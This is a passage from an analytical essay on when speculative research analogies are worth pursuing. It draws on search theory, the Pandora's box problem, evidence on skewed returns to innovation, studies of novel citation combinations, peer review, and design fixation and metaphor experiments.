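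A Pareto distribution has a much longer tail. With exponent 2 and a minimum of 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x², so one draw in 100 exceeds 10. The expected best draw rises roughly with the square root of the number of draws, from about 5.7 for ten draws to 17.7 for a hundred. Some of the difference from the exponential arises because the average Pareto draw is 2, twice the exponential average. But even as a multiple of the average draw, the expected best rises from 2.8 to 8.9 for the Pareto distribution, compared with only 2.9 to 5.2 for the exponential.

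If each draw subtracts 0.05 from the net return, exponential draws stop being worthwhile after the twentieth, because the next would add less than 0.05 on average. With the Pareto distribution, it is worth continuing to about 314 draws, or to about 78 if each subtracts twice as much. Whether research results have such a long tail should be measured, not assumed. The calculation also depends on someone being able to recognise the best result among hundreds.

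When only the best result counts, a second success is worth less, so it matters whether researchers develop analogies all at once or one at a time. Suppose that, in the example of the hundred analogies with the better first look, a second fruitful analogy would add nothing to the first. Researchers who develop every analogy that passes still spend 260.8, but their expected return falls from 360 to 198, so they lose 62.8 on average. The return is 198 because only one success counts and there is a 1 per cent chance that the first look rejects both fruitful analogies. If they instead develop those that pass one at a time in random order and stop at the first success, they spend only about 105 on average for the same expected return. Their expected gain is about 93, nearly as much as when both successes counted.

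### Which analogy to try first

Researchers who plan to stop when something works need to decide which idea to try first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, the economist Weitzman (1979) solved a general version of this problem. He imagined a character called Pandora who has several closed boxes, each containing an unknown prize. She pays to open each box and can keep only the best prize she finds, so she has to choose which box to open next and when to stop.

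In one of his examples, a research department is looking for a cheaper way to make a product. The alpha technology will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. The omega technology has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha also costs less to develop and takes half as long. If the department could develop only one of them, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But if it can develop one and then decide whether to develop the other, it should start with omega. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

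Weitzman's solution is to give each box a number, its reservation price, which is the prize Pandora would need to have in hand before opening the box stopped being worthwhile. For a project with only two outcomes the formula is simple. Suppose she already holds a result worth z. Trying a project with a chance p of yielding V costs c, and if it succeeds she is better off by V − z. She is indifferent when p × (V − z) = c, which gives

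z = V − c/p

She should try projects in order of z, highest first, and stop once her best result is worth more than the z of every remaining project.

When all successes are worth the same, this means starting with the project that has the highest chance of success per unit of time or money spent. If one hypothesis takes three days to test and another takes thirty, Peirce's advice to test the quick one first holds unless it is less than a tenth as likely to succeed.

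When prizes differ, the order can be surprising. Take a long shot and a safer project that cost the same to try:

| | Long shot | Safer project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Value of success (V) | 200 | 100 |
| Cost of a try (c) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value on its own (p × V − c) | 3 | 49 |
| Reservation price (z) | 150 | 98 |

The safer project is worth sixteen times as much on its own, but the long shot should be investigated first. Weitzman concludes that "Low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for early investigation." At first sight, this supports pursuing speculative analogies.

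But the advantage is tiny. Starting with the long shot is worth 51.02 researcher-months, and starting with the safer project is worth 51.00. If Pandora starts with the safer project, she will try the long shot next whether or not it succeeds, because even a success gives her only 100, which is less than the long shot's z of 150. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) explains a similar case in the same way, noting that a searcher who opens the safer box first will open the riskier one next whatever she finds. If Pandora starts with the long shot, she has a 2 per cent chance of finding 200 and saving the month she would have spent on the safer project, an average saving of 0.02 months.

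Weitzman's rule therefore gives researchers a reason to try a long shot early if they are going to try it anyway. It does not make the long shot more valuable, and a researcher with time for only one of these projects should choose the safer one.

Even the advice about order depends on the strong assumptions that delay does no harm, that Pandora can return to an earlier find without penalty, and that only her best find counts. If both successes counted, the order would make no difference, since she would try both projects either way and expect to gain 52. Delay matters more. The long shot's reservation price would fall from 150 to about 74 if waiting for its result reduced the value of everything afterwards by 2 per cent, and the safer project would then go first.

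Weitzman also calls it unrealistic that Pandora cannot abandon a project halfway, open several boxes at once or learn about one box from the contents of another. Researchers do all three. If ten comparisons with immune systems have failed, for instance, an eleventh probably looks less promising. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices still give the best strategy under many ways of learning during the search. But *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box* (Doval, 2017) finds that the best order for opening boxes and the rule for when to stop can change if the searcher may take a box without looking inside. Researchers do something like this when they rely on an analogy that nobody has checked.

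### Convexity and knowledge

*Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, by the essayist and former trader Taleb (2012), offers a more ambitious defence of trial and error. Taleb thinks that the convexity of payoffs drives discoveries, and that historians miss this when they argue about whether discoveries come from luck or from planned research. Roughly, a payoff is convex if a favourable surprise gains more than an equally large unfavourable one loses. For example, someone who buys a share option can lose only its price but may gain many times that amount.

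The first of Taleb's seven rules for research is that "Convexity is easier to attain than knowledge". When uncertainty is great enough, he argues, people gain more by improving their payoffs than by learning more. The success of trial and error depends on keeping the harm from errors small compared with the gains, and some errors make planes crash and buildings collapse.

The hundred analogies already have convex payoffs in this sense. A failure loses at most 25 researcher-months, including the first look, and a success gains at least 175. Yet developing all hundred without screening loses 2,100. Doubling the value of a success to 400 would still leave a loss of 1,700. Each success would have to be worth more than 1,250 for the programme to make a net gain, so convexity alone does not make trial and error worthwhile.

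Taleb's claim does better once researchers have a moderately good first look, because better payoffs then help more than better screening. The version that passes 10 per cent of sterile analogies loses 18.4. Improving knowledge so that only 5 per cent pass turns that loss into a gain of 99.2. Halving the cost of development instead gives a gain of 120.8, and doubling the value of a success gives 341.6.

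However, researchers have more control over how much time and money they spend than over how much their successes are worth, mainly because they can abandon failures sooner. To do that they have to recognise a failure, which takes the sort of knowledge that Taleb regards as harder to get. The buyer of an option can lose no more than its fixed price, even if she understands nothing about the company. A research project has no such limit, and people can spend years on an unproductive analogy. In research, then, convexity depends partly on knowledge, so the two are not really alternatives.

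Screening becomes a mistake if the payoffs are large enough. The better first look rejects a tenth of the fruitful analogies. When each success is worth 200 researcher-months, those rejections lose 40 researcher-months, while screening saves more than 2,000. But if each success were worth more than about 10,700 researcher-months, nearly 900 years of one person's work, the field would do better to skip the first look and develop all 100 analogies.

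### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

One difficulty with the break-even rule is that, however small p is, some value of V will make p × V larger than c. Someone with an analogy that has one chance in a billion of succeeding can justify 24 months of work by claiming that success would be worth more than 24 billion months. They can answer a lower estimate of the probability by claiming a higher value.

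Beckstead and Thomas (2020) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that this problem extends beyond one formula. They imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the payoff by ten for a very small increase in risk, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is good for an unimaginably long life but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its owner dies almost at once.

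Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of valuing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. If it is reckless, any sure gain is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough payoff. If it is timid, at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny increase in risk. If it is non-transitive, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

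A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is reckless if the value of an outcome has no upper limit, and timid if it has one. Both kinds of theory have uncomfortable consequences. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinitely valuable outcome, however small, above every certain outcome of finite value. Under timid theories, strangely, the best choice can depend on what happened in distant regions of space and time that the choice cannot affect.

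Most bets on research are far less extreme than this, partly because a success can save only so much research. A field of 500 people working for 20 years does 120,000 researcher-months of work. Suppose an analogy could make all of that work unnecessary, which is about the most it could save. Even if developing it took no work, a first look that takes one month would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were better than 1 in 120,000. That chance is still more than a million billion times greater than the one in the devil's last offer.

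Research also involves repeated bets. With a 2 per cent success rate, a programme that tries 100 analogies has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, and its supporters can check their estimate against the results. With a success rate of one in a billion, nobody could collect enough results to learn whether the estimate was right or a thousand times too high. So it makes sense to trust the break-even rule at odds of one in fifty, and perhaps one in a thousand, without deciding what to think about the devil's tickets.

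The limit on V disappears if people value a result by something other than the research it saves. Alignment researchers who believe their work could prevent a catastrophe may value a result by the number of lives at stake, which could include everyone who might ever live. Almost any analogy would then pass the break-even test, as would almost every other proposal for preventing the same catastrophe. Researchers would still have to choose among them, and since they all have the same V, the choice would depend on how likely each one is to work and how long it would take to find out.

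## Do unusual comparisons in science produce rare, large successes?

The calculations about a hundred analogies used invented numbers. Economists and sociologists have used real records, such as papers, patents and company accounts, to measure how unequal the returns to research are and whether work that joins distant subjects does better than other research. There is much less evidence about analogies themselves, or about whether anyone can recognise the good ones early.

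### Skewed returns

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The top 10 per cent of cases took between 48 and 93 per cent of the total return. Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, give the figures for each set:

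| Source of returns | Cases | Share of value in the top 10% | Exponent of the upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inventions with German patents | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| American inventions with German patents | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patent licences at six universities, 1991–94 | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Venture-capital investments (two samples) | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% | 0.97 and 0.90 |
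| Technology companies after their first sale of shares | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs of 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The last column describes roughly the most valuable quarter of each set. If the number of cases worth at least V is proportional to 1/V^a, then a is the exponent, and a smaller exponent means a longer tail. All of the measured exponents are smaller than the 2 in the earlier example of a Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and sample averages never stabilize as the sample grows. The infinity should not be taken literally, because Scherer and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, usually fits a whole data set better. Still, Scherer and Harhoff warn that the total return is hard to predict even for a large portfolio of projects.

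They also conclude that a technology programme should not be marked down for producing many economic failures, and that evaluators should look mainly at its few big successes. Defenders of speculative analogies argue much the same. But one of the data sets shows that skewed returns need not be high on average.

Scherer and colleagues followed 110 young technology companies that had venture-capital backing and first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. An investor who set aside $1,000 for each company in January 1983 would have had $534,580 at the end of 1995. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for $207,675 of that. The same $110,000 would have grown to $501,908 in the NASDAQ index, so the investor would have ended with only 6.5 per cent more than the index, even with all three winners. The other 107 investments ended about a third below the index. By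 the break-even rule, the investments as a whole were barely worthwhile, despite a few very large successes.

The patent figures cover only patents whose owners had paid DM 16,075 in fees to keep them in force for the full term, so they presumably leave out most of the worthless ones. The article *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reproduces earlier estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes, which include patents that owners let lapse. The skew in these estimates is smaller but still large. The top tenth of patents held 69 per cent of the value in France, 56 per cent in the United Kingdom and 47 per cent in Germany, while the bottom half held between 2 and 7 per cent.

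The high failure rate of projects does not by itself explain why returns are so skewed. Scherer and colleagues tested this with figures that Edwin Mansfield and his students had collected from 16 companies. On average, 57 per cent of research projects met their technical goals, 65 per cent of those reached the market, and 74 per cent of those earned an adequate return, for an overall success rate of 27 per cent. In a simulation with similar chances but the same potential profit for every project, the top tenth took only 23.8 per cent of the profits. To produce the skew in the real data, the potential profits also had to differ greatly. The same may be true of analogies, in which case an analogy's value depends on which problem it helps to solve as well as whether it helps at all.

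A small minority of scientific papers also collects a large share of citations. Most research on unusual combinations uses citations to measure success because they are easy to count, but they are a poor measure of value. A citation shows that one author mentioned another's work, not that the work was right or that the author used it. A paper that warns researchers that an approach fails may get few citations because nobody tries the approach afterwards. A misleading analogy can collect citations for years because everyone whose work relies on it has a reason to cite it. In *The Delayed Recognition of Scientific Novelty*, Lin, Evans and Wu (2021) add a second measure, disruption, the degree to which an article creates a new direction.

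The premise that payoffs are skewed is well supported for inventions, where value means money to the owner. It is very likely true for scientific ideas too, but nobody has measured their value directly.

### Distant combinations and highly cited work

If speculative analogies are a good source of rare successes, work that combines distant subjects should produce very large successes more often than other work. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, tested a version of this on patents. Patent offices sort inventions into technical subclasses, and he treated a combination of subclasses as familiar if inventors had used it often and recently. Inventions that used new combinations were less useful on average, judged by later citations, but their usefulness varied more, which allows for both failures and breakthroughs.

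Judged by all their successes, the inventors Fleming studied would have done better with familiar combinations, but the greater variation among unfamiliar ones could make up for their lower average if only the best success counts.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, looked at 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. They paired up the journals in each paper's references and counted how often each pair occurred across all papers published that year. Then they compared that count with the count expected if citations were shuffled at random. For example, in 1980, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, and with *Life Sciences* far less often.

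They described each paper with two numbers. The score of its middle pair shows how conventional its references are in general. The score of the pair a tenth of the way up from the most unusual shows whether it also contains combinations that are rarer than chance. They called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5 per cent for citations eight years after publication. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the number of hits per 100 papers was:

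| | No rare combinations | Some rare combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Less conventional overall | 2.05 | 5.33 |
| More conventional overall | 5.82 | 9.11 |

Papers with rare combinations were more often hits in both rows. But those with few conventional combinations were hits only slightly more often than the background rate of 5 in 100. The hit rate was highest among the 6.7 per cent of papers that added a few rare combinations to otherwise very conventional work. Uzzi and colleagues also found an advantage for rare combinations when they examined single authors, pairs and larger teams separately.

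This pattern fits some speculative analogies better than others. Bohr and Wheeler, for example, used one comparison from outside nuclear physics and otherwise relied on what nuclear physicists had measured. Someone who tried to rebuild a whole subject from ideas in other fields would be closer to the top right of the table.

A hit rate of 1 in 20 is too generous a standard for rare, large successes. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) used a stricter one in *Bias against Novelty in Science*. They searched the references of 661,643 research articles from 2001 for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave a new pair more weight if few other journals were regularly cited with both, which suggests that the journals' subjects are far apart. Eighty-nine per cent of the articles had no new pairs. They called an article highly novel if its total score was in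 the top 1 per cent of its field.

After 15 years, the highly novel papers were more likely than papers without new pairs to be among either the most cited or the least cited. Their odds of being in the top tenth for citations, rather than the middle 80 per cent, were 18 per cent higher, and their odds of being in the bottom tenth rather than the middle were 15 per cent higher. Their odds of reaching the top 1 per cent were 57 per cent higher. These comparisons allow for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration.

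If 1 in 100 ordinary papers reaches the top 1 per cent, odds that are 57 per cent higher mean that about 1.6 in 100 highly novel papers do. Similarly, if ordinary papers divide into 10 per cent at the top, 80 per cent in the middle and 10 per cent at the bottom, highly novel papers divide into about 11.4, 77.4 and 11.1 per cent. Highly novel papers are more likely to land at the top, as the argument for speculative analogies requires, but the difference is modest, and their chance of landing at the bottom is higher by almost as much.

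Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts*, built a model to predict which combinations of topics and journals would appear in papers and patents, and treated the ones it failed to predict as surprising. Surprising work was more likely to be highly cited, and it came most often from researchers who took results from their own field to readers in a distant one. This resembles analogy more than an unusual list of references does, because these researchers bring a way of solving problems to people who do not have it.

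### Late recognition and foreign readers

For the first two years after publication, the highly novel papers in the study by Wang and colleagues were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the top 1 per cent for citations. They moved ahead from the fourth year, and their lead grew through the fifteenth, the last year studied. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new pair but scored below the top 1 per cent of their field for novelty, took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage.

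Highly novel papers owed their success almost entirely to citations from other fields. Their odds of being in the top 1 per cent for such citations were 95 per cent higher than those of ordinary papers. In their own fields, they were significantly less likely to be top cited for the first seven years and had no significant advantage even after 15 years. They also appeared in journals with an impact factor (roughly, the average number of recent citations per article) about 17 per cent lower than that of comparable papers.

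Wang and colleagues see this as consistent with resistance from established researchers. A method borrowed for one subject may also be more useful in another, and the home field may have been right that the paper did little for its own problems. Citations are not enough to distinguish these explanations, which is a problem for anyone who wants a comparison to help a particular field. If a biologist's analogy with economics mostly helps computer scientists, science has gained, but the biologist's original question may be no closer to an answer.

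The delay also makes it harder to decide from early results which analogies to continue. A funder who checks citations after two years will tend to drop novel work just before it starts to do better.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

A longer upper tail does not show that risky work is worthwhile, because the projects that fail also need funding. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, a preprint of an article published in 2015, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) tried to work out whether risky work is worthwhile in biomedical chemistry. They built a network of chemicals from nearly 6.5 million abstracts, linking two chemicals whenever an article mentioned both. They divided projects into three kinds. A *repeat* project studies only known links, a *new* project connects known chemicals for the first time, and a *jump* introduces a chemical that was not in the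 network.

From 1983 to 2002, papers from repeat projects received 8.38 citations on average, those from new projects 11.00 and those from jumps 12.90. A scientist who wants only citations should therefore be indifferent between new and repeat projects when

P(new project succeeds) × 11.00 = P(repeat project succeeds) × 8.38

A new project breaks even if it is 76 per cent as likely as a repeat project to lead to a published paper, and a jump breaks even if it is 65 per cent as likely. For instance, if 80 per cent of repeat projects lead to a paper, at least 61 per cent of new projects and 52 per cent of jumps have to do so.

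Foster and colleagues think it unlikely that the risky projects succeed this often, and conclude that the extra citations do not make up for the extra risk. This is plausible, but they are guessing the success rate, because their data, as they acknowledge, contain only projects that led to a publication. The calculation also assumes that all three kinds of project take the same time. If jumps take twice as long, they have to succeed more often than repeats to be worthwhile, which is impossible if more than 77 per cent of repeats succeed.

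They found that very highly cited papers and papers by the winners of 137 scientific prizes used risky strategies more often than the average paper. They suggest that scientists take risks in the hope of such recognition. That gamble would make sense for someone who valued a prize far more than the same number of citations spread over a career. Whether it makes sense for science as a whole depends on whether prizewinning discoveries are worth that much more, which can't be determined from citations.

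Another of their results is less encouraging for distant analogies. They divided new links into *consolidations*, which join chemicals in the same cluster of related chemicals, and *bridges*, which join chemicals in different clusters. Bridges more closely resemble comparisons between distant subjects, but the strategies most over-represented among top-cited papers were jumps and new consolidations. Winners of the most elite prizes also introduced new links within clusters more often than typical scientists did. Foster and colleagues suggest that a new link inside a cluster attracts the attention of the community already working there. An unexpected connection may do best when the same people already care about both things it connects.

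### References are only a proxy for analogies

These studies counted pairs of journals, patent subclasses or chemicals, not analogies. Combining distant references is only a rough proxy for using an analogy.

Wang and colleagues describe a highly novel paper whose main analogy was not a distant one. In 2001 Peter Klein and his colleagues discovered that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, inhibits histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps to keep genes switched off. Their paper cited 42 journals in the database, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these pairs were new, which put the paper in the top 1 per cent of its field for novelty. The new pairs joined a journal on gene expression with journals on psychiatry and its drugs, because Klein's group had connected two bodies of knowledge about the same drug. The main analogy in their experiments was between two chemicals, valproic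 acid and trichostatin A, which was already known to inhibit the enzyme.

The proxy can also miss borrowed ideas, because a scientist can take an idea from a distant subject without citing anything, especially if the idea is familiar. Meitner and Frisch needed only a simple fact about drops to explain fission, and their short letter would probably have had a low novelty score.

Critics also doubt that the indicators measure novelty. Fontana and colleagues (2020), in *New and atypical combinations*, tested both kinds of indicator on physics papers, including some connected with Nobel Prizes. The indicator based on first-time combinations was poor at distinguishing novel papers from others, and the one based on atypical combinations overlapped with interdisciplinarity. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) similarly objects that proxies based on citations mix novelty with popularity.

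Both studies' indicators are stricter than a simple count of disciplines. Wang and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the new journal pairs crossed disciplines, but fewer than 8 per cent of the pairs that crossed disciplines were new. Uzzi and colleagues found that only about 40 per cent of interdisciplinary pairs in the 1990s were rarer than expected by chance. These figures do not show that the indicators pick out good or original ideas.

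Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if a later paper used it again within three years. They did this to exclude trivial combinations, and checked their main results against other choices. But a success rate for unusual ideas would be too high if it left out the combinations that nobody took up. All of these studies also leave out projects that never led to a publication or patent, so they probably understate how often risky work fails.

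### Analogies in laboratories and design contests

The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories to find out how working scientists use analogies, and he describes what he saw in *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995). The biologists used analogies often. Most came from closely related research, such as another experiment on the same organism or a similar gene in a related organism. They seldom made comparisons with distant subjects, and mainly did so to explain something to each other rather than to solve a problem.

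A biologist who asks whether a gene in one virus works like a similar gene in another is likely to learn something, because the two viruses share ancestors and much of their chemistry. She can also check quickly with methods she already has. By Hesse's standards the analogy is strong, and there are few properties that the viruses are not yet known to share or differ in. The laboratories Dunbar studied may have gained much from analogies of this kind, but that is little reason to pursue comparisons between viruses and stock markets.

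The observations don't rule out the argument from rare successes. If distant analogies matter only once in several thousand attempts, someone who watches a few laboratories for some months will almost certainly miss the one that matters. But Dunbar's work does undermine the idea that most everyday progress by analogy comes from distant comparisons.

In *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?*, Chan, Dow and Schunn (2015) studied ideas submitted to a dozen design challenges on a website where people listed the sources that had inspired them. They used text analysis to estimate how conceptually distant each source was from the problem. Ideas with more distant sources did no better than ideas with closer ones, and if anything did worse.

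The study included people who failed as well as those who succeeded, so it avoids the worst problem with famous examples. But it counted an idea as successful if the judges shortlisted it, and that measure doesn't distinguish a good idea from an extraordinary one. The study could therefore show that distant inspiration does not raise the usual chance of success, but not whether it produces a few results of enormous value. Design challenges also tend to have a deadline and many acceptable answers, whereas a scientist may turn to a distant comparison because there are no closer ones left to try.

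### Can reviewers recognise successes early?

If nobody can tell good proposals from bad ones, a field has little choice but to try many of them or pick at random. The best-known evidence on whether reviewers can tell comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most academic medical research in the United States and asks panels of scientists to score applications.

Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, compared the review scores of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants with their outcomes. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer highly cited papers, after allowing for the applicant's record. So the panels seemed to have some ability to judge the ideas themselves, including which were likely to produce large successes.

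Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They concentrated on grants that had scored in the best 20 per cent, where most funding decisions are now made, and found that the scores hardly distinguished the more productive grants from the less productive.

The two findings are compatible. Reviewers can separate strong applications from weak ones, and their scores predict success to some degree in a large enough sample, but the scores are too imprecise to rank the strong applications. This fits the moderate version of the premise that nobody can pick winners. It also suggests that a first look can be useful without being very accurate, as the arithmetic of screening requires. Neither study could follow the rejected applications, so neither can show how many large successes the panels turned away.

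Wang and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Boudreau and colleagues had evaluators score research proposals at an American medical school. The experimenters measured a proposal's novelty by the share of its pairs of medical subject terms that had never appeared together in the literature. Evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals.

Reviewers' low scores for novel proposals could reflect prejudice or a reasonable judgement that such proposals usually fail. To find out which, a funder would have to support a random selection of the low-scoring proposals and track the results. The slow recognition of novel papers is some evidence of prejudice, because it shows that colleagues undervalue some good unusual work even after they can read the results. But those papers had already passed journal peer review, so they were probably better than the average novel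 proposal.

Markets are not obviously better than panels at identifying large successes early. In the study of technology companies, share prices moved almost at random from month to month. Scherer and colleagues also tested whether the first three years' trend helped predict later prices. Among companies with a rising early trend and a significant result, the trend continued for six and reversed for 13. If thousands of investors with money at stake could not tell early which companies would become very valuable, a few scientists with an unfamiliar analogy may not do much better.

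Noticing a failure, however, is different from predicting a great success. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, point out that a well-structured analogy specifies what must be true of the target for the comparison to hold. When the parts depend on one another, a single important mismatch can invalidate the whole comparison. Such an analogy can fail quickly, whereas a loose one can survive almost any finding because it makes few specific claims. Researchers can therefore learn more from a first look at an analogy by asking beforehand which mismatch would make them stop pursuing it.

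### Why famous analogies cannot supply a success rate

Gentner and Jeziorski give a good example of a successful analogy. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared heat passing through an engine with water going over a waterfall. The power of a waterfall depends on the amount of water and the height of the drop, and Carnot reasoned that the power of a heat engine must likewise depend on the amount of heat and the difference in temperature. A waterfall's power is exactly proportional to its height. Carnot did not know whether an engine's power was proportional to the temperature difference, so he made this a question to investigate. Like most of his contemporaries, he wrongly thought heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed, but the ideal engine he described became a foundation of thermodynamics.

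Gentner and Jeziorski contrast Carnot with the alchemists, who used vast numbers of metaphors and analogies between about 300 BC and AD 1600 and attributed great power to them. A list of the great analogies of science will include Carnot's waterfall but almost none of the alchemists' comparisons. The list would be the same even if ten thousand comparisons had been unproductive or misleading for every one that succeeded, so it can't show how often such comparisons fail.

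Counting the alchemists' analogies might not help much either. Gentner and Jeziorski argue that the alchemists followed different rules for analogy than modern scientists, who are supposed to match each part of the source with one part of the target, borrow connected relations rather than isolated likenesses, and avoid mixing several sources. If careful analogies succeed more often than careless ones, no single success rate covers both, so anyone who quotes a rate has to say which kind they counted.

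The same problem affects the historical examples in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. Shimi quotes the investor Paul Graham, who said that practically all the most successful start-ups seemed lame at first. Graham advises responding to a lame-sounding idea by asking, "What Microsoft is this the Altair Basic of?" (Microsoft's first product was a version of the programming language Basic for the Altair, an early hobbyist computer.) In calculations by Scherer and colleagues, $1,000 set aside in 1983 for Microsoft shares became $129,958 by the end of 1995. But by then stock exchanges had removed 35 of the 110 other companies from their listings, often because of bankruptcy, even though those companies had been promising enough to attract venture capital. Examples drawn only from the most successful start-ups leave out companies like these.

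Shimi says that most brilliant ideas looked like garbage at first, and one reader replied that a lot of garbage did too. A made-up example shows why the reply matters. Suppose that 1 idea in 100 is brilliant, and that 90 per cent of the brilliant ideas and 99 per cent of the others look like garbage at first. Shimi's claim is then true, but an idea that looks like garbage has only a 0.9 per cent chance of being brilliant, while one that looks promising has a 9 per cent chance. To know whether looking bad should count against an idea, and by how much, we need to know how the failures looked at first, and histories of successful ideas leave that out.

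A proper count would have to start when people propose analogies, before anyone knows the results. Researchers would write down each analogy's source and target, what they hoped to learn and what they would accept as success. They would also record how many months they spent on it and when they gave up. The count would have to follow each analogy for at least ten years, since Wang and colleagues found that some novel work takes that long to show an advantage. At the end, judges with no stake in the analogy would decide whether it had contributed to the result, because people sometimes add a comparison after finding the answer another way. The count would also need a comparison group of similar researchers who spent the same time on ordinary methods.

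The count would also have to include many analogies. Out of 200, a success rate of 2 per cent yields 4 successes on average and a rate of 3 per cent yields 6, a difference that chance could easily produce. Out of 2,000, the averages are 40 and 60, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. Few fields have 2,000 speculative analogies to follow, but a smaller register could still show a funder, within a few years, how much time the failures took and how soon researchers abandoned them.

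## Can a bad analogy hold a field back?

A sterile analogy wastes only the time of the people who work on it, but conceptual lock-in can waste the time of a whole field. The break-even rule makes no allowance for this. With lock-in included, a bet on an analogy is worth making when

p × V − c − q × L > 0

The terms p, V and c mean the same as before. The new terms are q, the chance of lock-in, and L, the research time that lock-in wastes.

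L grows with the number of researchers who later adopt the analogy, but the time spent trying it does not. If 50 researchers each lose one month a year for ten years, L is 500 researcher-months. If 500 researchers do, it is 5,000. In the earlier example, a bet with no risk of lock-in broke even at a success rate of 12 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of losing 500 researcher-months raises the break-even rate to 14.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of losing 5,000 raises it to 37 per cent.

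In the example of the hundred analogies, the field gained 99.2 researcher-months with the better first look. That gain disappears if the whole programme has more than about a 20 per cent chance of causing one lock-in that wastes 500 researcher-months. Researchers develop 6.7 of the hundred analogies on average, so the limit is about 3 per cent for each one they develop. If the lock-in wastes 5,000 researcher-months, that limit falls to about 0.3 per cent.

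Screening for fruitful analogies does not remove this danger, because an analogy can produce useful results at first and hinder research later. Nobody has measured q or L for a real field, but there is evidence about several ways a framing might persist, starting with individual habits.

### Copying a flawed example

In 1991 David Jansson and Steven Smith reported experiments in which designers, including engineering students and practising engineers, worked alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks and a spill-proof coffee cup. According to *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, half of the designers saw a picture of an example design before they started, and the other half received only the problem. *Design Fixation* reports that the experimenters presented the picture as a guide to the format of the answers.

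The examples had deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the instructions. Designers who had seen them tended to repeat their main features anyway, even when the experimenters told them to avoid particular features. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. When Purcell and Gero later repeated the experiment with two professions, mechanical engineers fixated on the examples but industrial designers did not, so training may make a difference.

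The coffee cup results suggest that people who borrow from a model may copy parts they have good reason to leave out, even after a warning. But the designers in the experiment were given an example rather than an analogy, and they didn't have colleagues to point out the flaw or years to notice it themselves.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

A comparison may also affect how people think a problem should be handled. In *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011), 485 students read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. Of those who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed more enforcement, such as extra police or jails, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed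 looking for root causes or making social reforms. Only 3 per cent said that the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

A single word, "beast" or "virus", had a similar effect in a second experiment. But the word had no effect when people only thought of a synonym for it before reading a report that left it out. So people had to connect the word with crime for it to have an effect.

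In the experiment that most resembles scientific research, participants chose which of four topics they would investigate before advising the city. Forty per cent of the "beast" group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22 per cent of the "virus" group. If scientists behave the same way, a framing could influence which evidence they collect, and that evidence could then seem to support the framing. The metaphor had no effect on this choice when it came in the last sentence of the report instead of the first.

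In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphors also affected people who chose from a list of solutions. Gerard Steen and his co-authors did not find the effect in the four experiments they ran for *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version of the report without a metaphor, removed other metaphors that might have supported the main one, and asked some participants for their views beforehand.

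Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered with new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They found that opinion about crime had since shifted, but the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. They concluded that such studies need carefully controlled materials and up-to-date information about what people already think.

An effect this sensitive to wording, timing and public opinion is probably small. The participants were also ordinary readers who spent a few minutes on the task. Scientists know much more about their subject, which should make them harder to sway, but they may hear the same framing for decades.

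### Communities that settle too early

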